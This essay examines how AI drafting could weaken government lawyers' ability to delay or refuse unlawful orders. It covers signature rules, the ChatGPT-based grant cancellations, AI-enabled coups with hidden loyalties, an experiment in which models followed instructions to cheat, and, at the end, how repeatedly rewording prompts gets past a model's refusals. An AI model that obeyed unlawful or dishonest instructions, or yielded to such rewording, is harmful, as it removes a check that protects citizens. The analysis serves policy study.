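Other statutes limit who that lawyer can be. Congress reserves most federal litigation to officers of the Justice Department, and it forbids the department to pay anyone without a state licence to work as a lawyer. The McDade-Murtha Amendment subjects those lawyers to state ethics rules. The amendment confirmed that the attorney general had no authority to exempt the department's lawyers from those rules, according to a House report quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2026) comment on the department's proposal to review bar complaints itself. In its first regulations under the amendment, the department accepted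 that its lawyers answer mainly to the states that license them and the courts where they practise.

Indictments also need a government lawyer's signature, and only a short list of people may be in the room while a grand jury hears evidence. The lawyer who signs must lawfully hold their post, which is why Lindsey Halligan's indictment of Comey failed.

The law reserves some powers for particular officials. A 1968 law let federal prosecutors apply for a wiretap only if the attorney general, or an assistant attorney general he had specially designated, approved the application. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court found that the attorney general's executive assistant had approved one in his name, and it threw out the evidence. The justices quoted the Senate's explanation that if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person". In a companion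 case, the paperwork named someone else, but the court let the evidence in because the attorney general had made the decision himself. Courts would presumably also throw out the evidence if an attorney general let an AI model approve applications in his name.

Federal law also protects phone companies that help with surveillance if they have a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other law-enforcement officials that no court order is needed. The White House counsel is not among those officials. That may be why someone thought in March 2004 that the companies should know who had approved President Bush's programme. In 2008 Congress gave the companies a way to get the lawsuits over the programme dismissed even without such a certification. One of the conditions it accepted was that the government's letters had described the surveillance as "determined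 to be lawful", but Congress did not specify by whom.

The Constitution also restricts who may hold an office. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, imagines an AI system built for the president alone, with separate agents for briefings, legal analysis and other work. He asks whether agents that effectively replaced cabinet members would count as "Officers of the United States". No court has had to answer, but a yes seems unlikely, since officers take an oath and the Senate confirms the senior ones. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, also notes that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has long held that a president cannot delegate certain acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. The same office advised in 2005 that an aide may put the president's signature on a document once he has made the decision, so the law tolerates a machine signing for the president more easily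 than one deciding for him.

Many of the documents that mattered most in earlier disputes fall outside all these rules. Statutes make the attorney general responsible for advising the president on the law, but they do not require any particular lawyer to write or sign an OLC opinion. OLC reviews executive orders because a 1962 executive order gives the attorney general that job, and a president could rewrite that order. No signature rule like the one for wiretaps applied to John Yoo's surveillance opinions or the opinion on the boat strikes. A president who wanted an AI model to write such opinions would need only an official willing to adopt them.

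### Why responsibility attaches to people

A signature rule works because the signer can be punished. In 1989 the Supreme Court said the purpose of Rule 11 was to "bring home to the individual signer his personal, nondelegable responsibility". Judges can fine lawyers who file false papers, hold them in contempt, or refer them to the bodies that license them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI, but punished them for filing the fake cases and then standing by them when the court asked questions.

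People who rely on legal cover also need it to come from a person. The defence of entrapment by estoppel depends on an official's assurance, so a soldier who had only asked a chatbot would probably not have it. If the Pentagon's general counsel adopted the chatbot's answer, the soldier would have an official assurance and the general counsel would be accountable for it. When Admiral Boyce asked in March 2003 whether the Iraq war was lawful, he already had access to long legal arguments, but he wanted the attorney general's assurance.

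Judges also want someone they can question. In February 2026 Julie Le, an immigration lawyer on loan to the US attorney's office in Minnesota, had to explain to a judge why the government kept failing to obey orders to release detained migrants. "This job sucks," she told him, and she said she would welcome a contempt order because she might then get some sleep. Software could have written her replies in dozens of cases, but the judge wanted an explanation from someone he could hold responsible.

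Signature rules can become a formality, though. In 2010 an employee of the mortgage company GMAC admitted signing thousands of foreclosure documents a month without checking them, and other lenders had done the same. The banks eventually agreed to a $25 billion settlement, but many families had already lost their homes. A lawyer who signs whatever a model produces would likewise satisfy the form of Rule 11 until somebody noticed.

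### The argument that AI weakens the veto

Officials who resist a president's orders have reasons that a machine lacks, according to O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. The law protects officials from punishment if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The three scholars expect the government to optimise its AI systems for obedience to their superiors, and ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise. They also expect less wrongdoing to come to light, because agencies will build these systems to keep secrets, and officials may give them the most controversial work for that reason. Software can also act before a court has time to intervene. None of the three opposes AI in government, and some of them want a good deal of it.

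Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could act as the president's "cognitive proxy". No president has been able to supervise some three million employees, so civil servants could quietly resist him or not know what he wanted. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would check every memo with it. The model could also generate a presidential opinion on questions he had never considered.

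That prospect is especially awkward for government lawyers because Executive Order 14215 makes Trump's legal views binding on every executive branch employee. At present, he or the attorney general has to hold a view before it can bind anyone. If a model could produce one for every question an agency raised, a general counsel's own judgement would rarely count. Litigants could reasonably contest whether a view the president never formed is really his.

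Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the broadest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. If AI can do the jobs of those people, the check disappears. The paper describes leaders deploying AI systems loyal only to them, insiders building hidden loyalties into widely used systems, and small groups keeping the most powerful systems to themselves. It deals mainly with soldiers, hackers and strategists, but the reasoning also applies to lawyers.

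Lawyers' refusals have worked mainly through delay, exposure and shortages of staff, and AI drafting could weaken all three. A replacement lawyer with a capable model could get through the file in an evening. Fewer colleagues would see a draft before it took effect, so fewer could raise the alarm. In 2003 Patrick Philbin found the flaws in Yoo's surveillance opinions because he had inherited the work and decided to read it, and a smaller staff would make such chance discoveries rarer. One signatory could also keep up with far more lawsuits, which would ease the shortage that has caused the Justice Department to miss so many deadlines since 2025.

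### An office of 25 lawyers

A simple calculation shows how much the number of lawyers needed can matter. Suppose an office of 25 receives an order that most of its lawyers think unlawful. Each has a 10 per cent chance of complying and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them comply is the sum, for every number *j* from *k* to 25, of

C(25, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(25 − *j*)

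where C(25, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* lawyers from 25. For a single lawyer there is a shortcut. All 25 refuse with probability 0.9^25, or about 7 per cent, so at least one complies about 93 per cent of the time.

| Willing lawyers needed | Chance the office supplies them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.008% |

About one in 12,700 orders that need ten lawyers would be carried out. If AI drafting let one lawyer do the work alone, the leader would nearly always succeed. If it only cut the number needed to three, he would succeed nearly half the time.

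The assumption that lawyers decide independently is unrealistic. They talk to each other, answer to the same superiors and read the same order, which may be clearly illegal or merely dubious. A threat like Pam Bondi's memo reaches all of them at once, and refusing is easier when colleagues are refusing too.

Suppose instead that one order in five is plausible enough, or comes with enough pressure, that each lawyer has a 50 per cent chance of complying, and that no lawyer will comply with the other four. Averaged over all the orders, each lawyer still complies 10 per cent of the time. But the leader finds at least one willing lawyer for only 20 per cent of orders, and at least ten for about 18 per cent. AI that reduced the number of lawyers he needs from ten to one would raise his chance of finding enough of them by only about two percentage points.

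Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes. The division heads who joined Richard Donoghue's conference call in January 2021 behaved much like the second office, because they refused together. Lawyers who never consult each other behave more like the first office, and AI drafting would make the most difference there.

Leaders can also improve their odds without software. If loyal hiring raised each lawyer's chance of complying to 40 per cent, an office whose lawyers decided independently would supply ten willing lawyers more than half the time. Signature rules can reduce the odds. If the law accepted signatures from only three of the original 25, the chance that at least one would comply falls to 27 per cent. If all three refused, the leader would have to replace them, and the rules on appointments could slow him down.

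### The argument that it does not

Drafting was rarely the hard part in the best-known cases. Jeffrey Clark had a finished letter to Georgia in December 2020 but could not get the signatures it needed to be useful. Yoo wrote his surveillance opinions almost alone. The German cabinet legalised the Röhm killings in a single sentence. A language model would have improved only the wording of these documents.

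AI may also make signatures matter more. When anyone can produce a respectable legal memorandum in minutes, a general or a judge can infer very little from the fact that one exists, and has more reason to ask who endorses it. Steven Engel objected to how Trump would have to get Clark's letter signed, so a better draft would not have met his objection.

Rozenshtein accepts part of this. In a conversation with Jack Goldsmith, the former head of OLC, he said that courts would probably always require a person to stand up and represent the United States. Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that anyone could train a system on a president's preferences well enough to predict a decision such as the second strike on a boat in September 2025. He thought officials who deliberate learn things that no record of past speeches contains. He also doubted that the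 US government was competent to build such a system within three to five years.

Rozenshtein replied that the system only has to be better than the human officials a president relies on now, and that even a 10 per cent increase in executive power would matter a great deal. He expected AI to make the most difference in routine decisions, such as scoring asylum applications, where a central office could adjust the results for every case at once.

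That distinction seems right for lawyers as well. AI drafting changes little when a leader needs one prestigious signature, but much more when he needs a large volume of competent work, such as defending hundreds of lawsuits, drafting dozens of regulations or processing thousands of deportations. One reluctant lawyer has little effect on work of that kind. A hundred can slow the government considerably, but those hundred are the ones AI could most easily replace.

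### Legal work the US government already gives to AI

The Justice Department seems to be using AI mostly because it is short of time. Its 2025 inventory lists 315 uses, up 31 per cent in a year, and classes 114 as "high-impact" because they could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Two years earlier it had reported four. Most of the 315 uses have nothing to do with legal advice, and many concern prisons or criminal investigations. But the Civil Division, which defends the government in court, went from one use to 17, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Some of these are meant to cut the time lawyers spend on research and project management, and another to reduce the backlog at the depleted Office of Immigration Litigation. These projects could help the department get round reluctant lawyers even if it did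 not choose them for that purpose.

The department has also deployed research tools from LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg and shown interest in testing an AI legal assistant, according to an article in the National Law Review. The article warns that prosecutors in local offices may still have fewer tools than large defence firms, because they must wait for procurement, security approval and training. For now, the department's AI seems to help lawyers more than replace them, and only four entries in the inventory involve agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

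In January 2026 ProPublica reported a more ambitious plan at the Transportation Department, which intended to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, had reportedly told staff that they did not need perfect rules. "We want good enough," he said. Because Zerzan wanted to speed up the drafting, the plan did not need to overcome a refusal from the department's chief lawyer. But staff who would have spent months on a rule would have had less time and fewer occasions to object.

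In November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, disclosed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. According to the ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026), the alleged misconduct included giving confidential documents to a public AI platform and misleading a judge about how AI-generated errors had got into a court filing. The referrals went to an internal review unit, which can make recommendations to state bars.

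Both allegations concern what people did with AI, and in the court case the problem was partly a lawyer's answers to a judge. The errors are weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026, because courts hear about the filings that go wrong and seldom learn how much AI contributed to the rest. They do show how quickly whoever signed is held responsible. But the office that enforces that responsibility inside the department has shrunk from 29 employees to 16 since Trump returned to power, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If the department also gained the power to review complaints before state bars could, a lawyer who signed unread AI drafts on its orders would have much less reason to fear discipline.

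### The ChatGPT grant cancellations

A federal court has ruled on officials' use of a model to make decisions. In early 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums, research and documentaries. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment's acting chair, relying on information from subordinates, then cancelled some 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

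Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that ChatGPT flagged, among other things, a whaling museum that wanted to be inclusive and a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873. It flagged the film on the grounds that the event had affected Black civil rights.

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to direct them. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reported that her opinion was 143 pages long. She found that the government had punished disfavoured ideas and treated grants differently because they mentioned a race or sex. The government's lawyers argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon rejected this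 because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test. She held that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes" and permanently barred the government from carrying out the cancellations.

Under the ruling, officials cannot excuse a decision by saying that an AI made it. The case is also evidence against the prediction that AI will make abuses harder to expose. If two officials had sorted the grants by talking to each other, they might have left no record of their reasons. Here the prompts and answers were in writing, and Ascher calls that kind of evidence extremely rare in constitutional cases.

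Agencies may learn to keep fewer records. OLC has already told the president that he need not obey the Presidential Records Act. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential AI system unless it preserved its prompts, outputs and logs. The same condition seems sensible for any AI system that drafts legal opinions.

The ruling also came roughly a year after the cancellations, and the judge could not make up for the lost time. A much smaller team than usual had sorted the grants, so fewer people familiar with them had a chance to object beforehand.

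### Whether models could refuse instead

Developers could, in principle, replace the lost human veto by building systems that refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published a set of principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. It instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is close to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's: power grabs have needed many people's help, and replacing those people with AI might remove a check. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power fairly, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's rules for its models also prohibit using them to erode participation in civic life.

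A model applying such rules would often lack the knowledge that made human refusals possible. Donoghue knew that Clark's letter was false because he was overseeing the investigations it described. A model asked to draft the same letter would have had no way to check Clark's claims. Officials can also divide a task so that no single request looks improper. ChatGPT answered a narrow question about each grant, and nothing in that question showed that the government would use the answer to cancel the grant on unconstitutional grounds.

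In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose another approach, which is to design AI agents to refuse to break at least the most important laws, even when their users order them to. Otherwise, they warn, governments could acquire "AI henchmen", loyal agents with no scruples about crime. O'Keefe and colleagues now also ask whether government systems could comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress.

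In their conversation, Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why a more obedient executive would be a problem if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein answered that this argument depends heavily on the AI obeying the law, and that nobody is sure how to train a model to do that or whether Congress could require it.

A harder problem is deciding whose reading of the law the model should follow. A model that deferred to OLC would have advised White House staff in April 2026 that they could ignore the Presidential Records Act. One that followed the Supreme Court's 1977 decision on Nixon's papers would have refused to give that advice. The first model would add nothing to the check that government lawyers provide. The second would sometimes overrule the executive's official position, and the president's lawyers would call that unconstitutional.

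The US government has also been trying to remove developers' restrictions. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to write into its AI contracts a right to "any lawful use" of the technology. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California blocked those measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

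In practice, a contract that allows "any lawful use" allows any use that the government's own lawyers call lawful, so the machine's limits depend on the same lawyers whose independence is in doubt. OLC concluded that the boat strikes were lawful in an opinion that the public still cannot read. The government's position does have some merit, because a private company is no more accountable to voters than a civil servant is, and a military that depends on a supplier's moral judgements could lose a tool in the middle of an operation.

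If one supplier refuses, a government can turn to another or run a model itself. In early 2025 DOGE reportedly used Llama 2, which Meta had released for download, to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can run the model without asking. Retraining can also remove such a model's safety training. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says it also builds some specialised models that the constitution does not cover.

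Experiments give some reason to worry that models will follow improper instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people and language models report die rolls on someone else's behalf, with higher reports earning more money. When explicitly told to cheat, the models complied much more often than the people did. Forbidding cheating outright reduced it but did not reliably end it. The models in the study are old by late 2026 standards, and lying about dice is very different from certifying an illegal surveillance order. A more relevant experiment would give models and government lawyers the same unlawful order, with the same file and the same pressure from superiors.

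An official could easily get around a model that usually refused improper requests by rewording them. If the model refused nine times out of ten and each result were independent, an official who tried 25 wordings would have about a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one usable draft. The odds would be the same with 25 lawyers who each had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, but asking them would take days, and those who refused would be witnesses. Prompting the model 25 times would take an afternoon, and the only record of its refusals might be a log controlled by the official's own agency.
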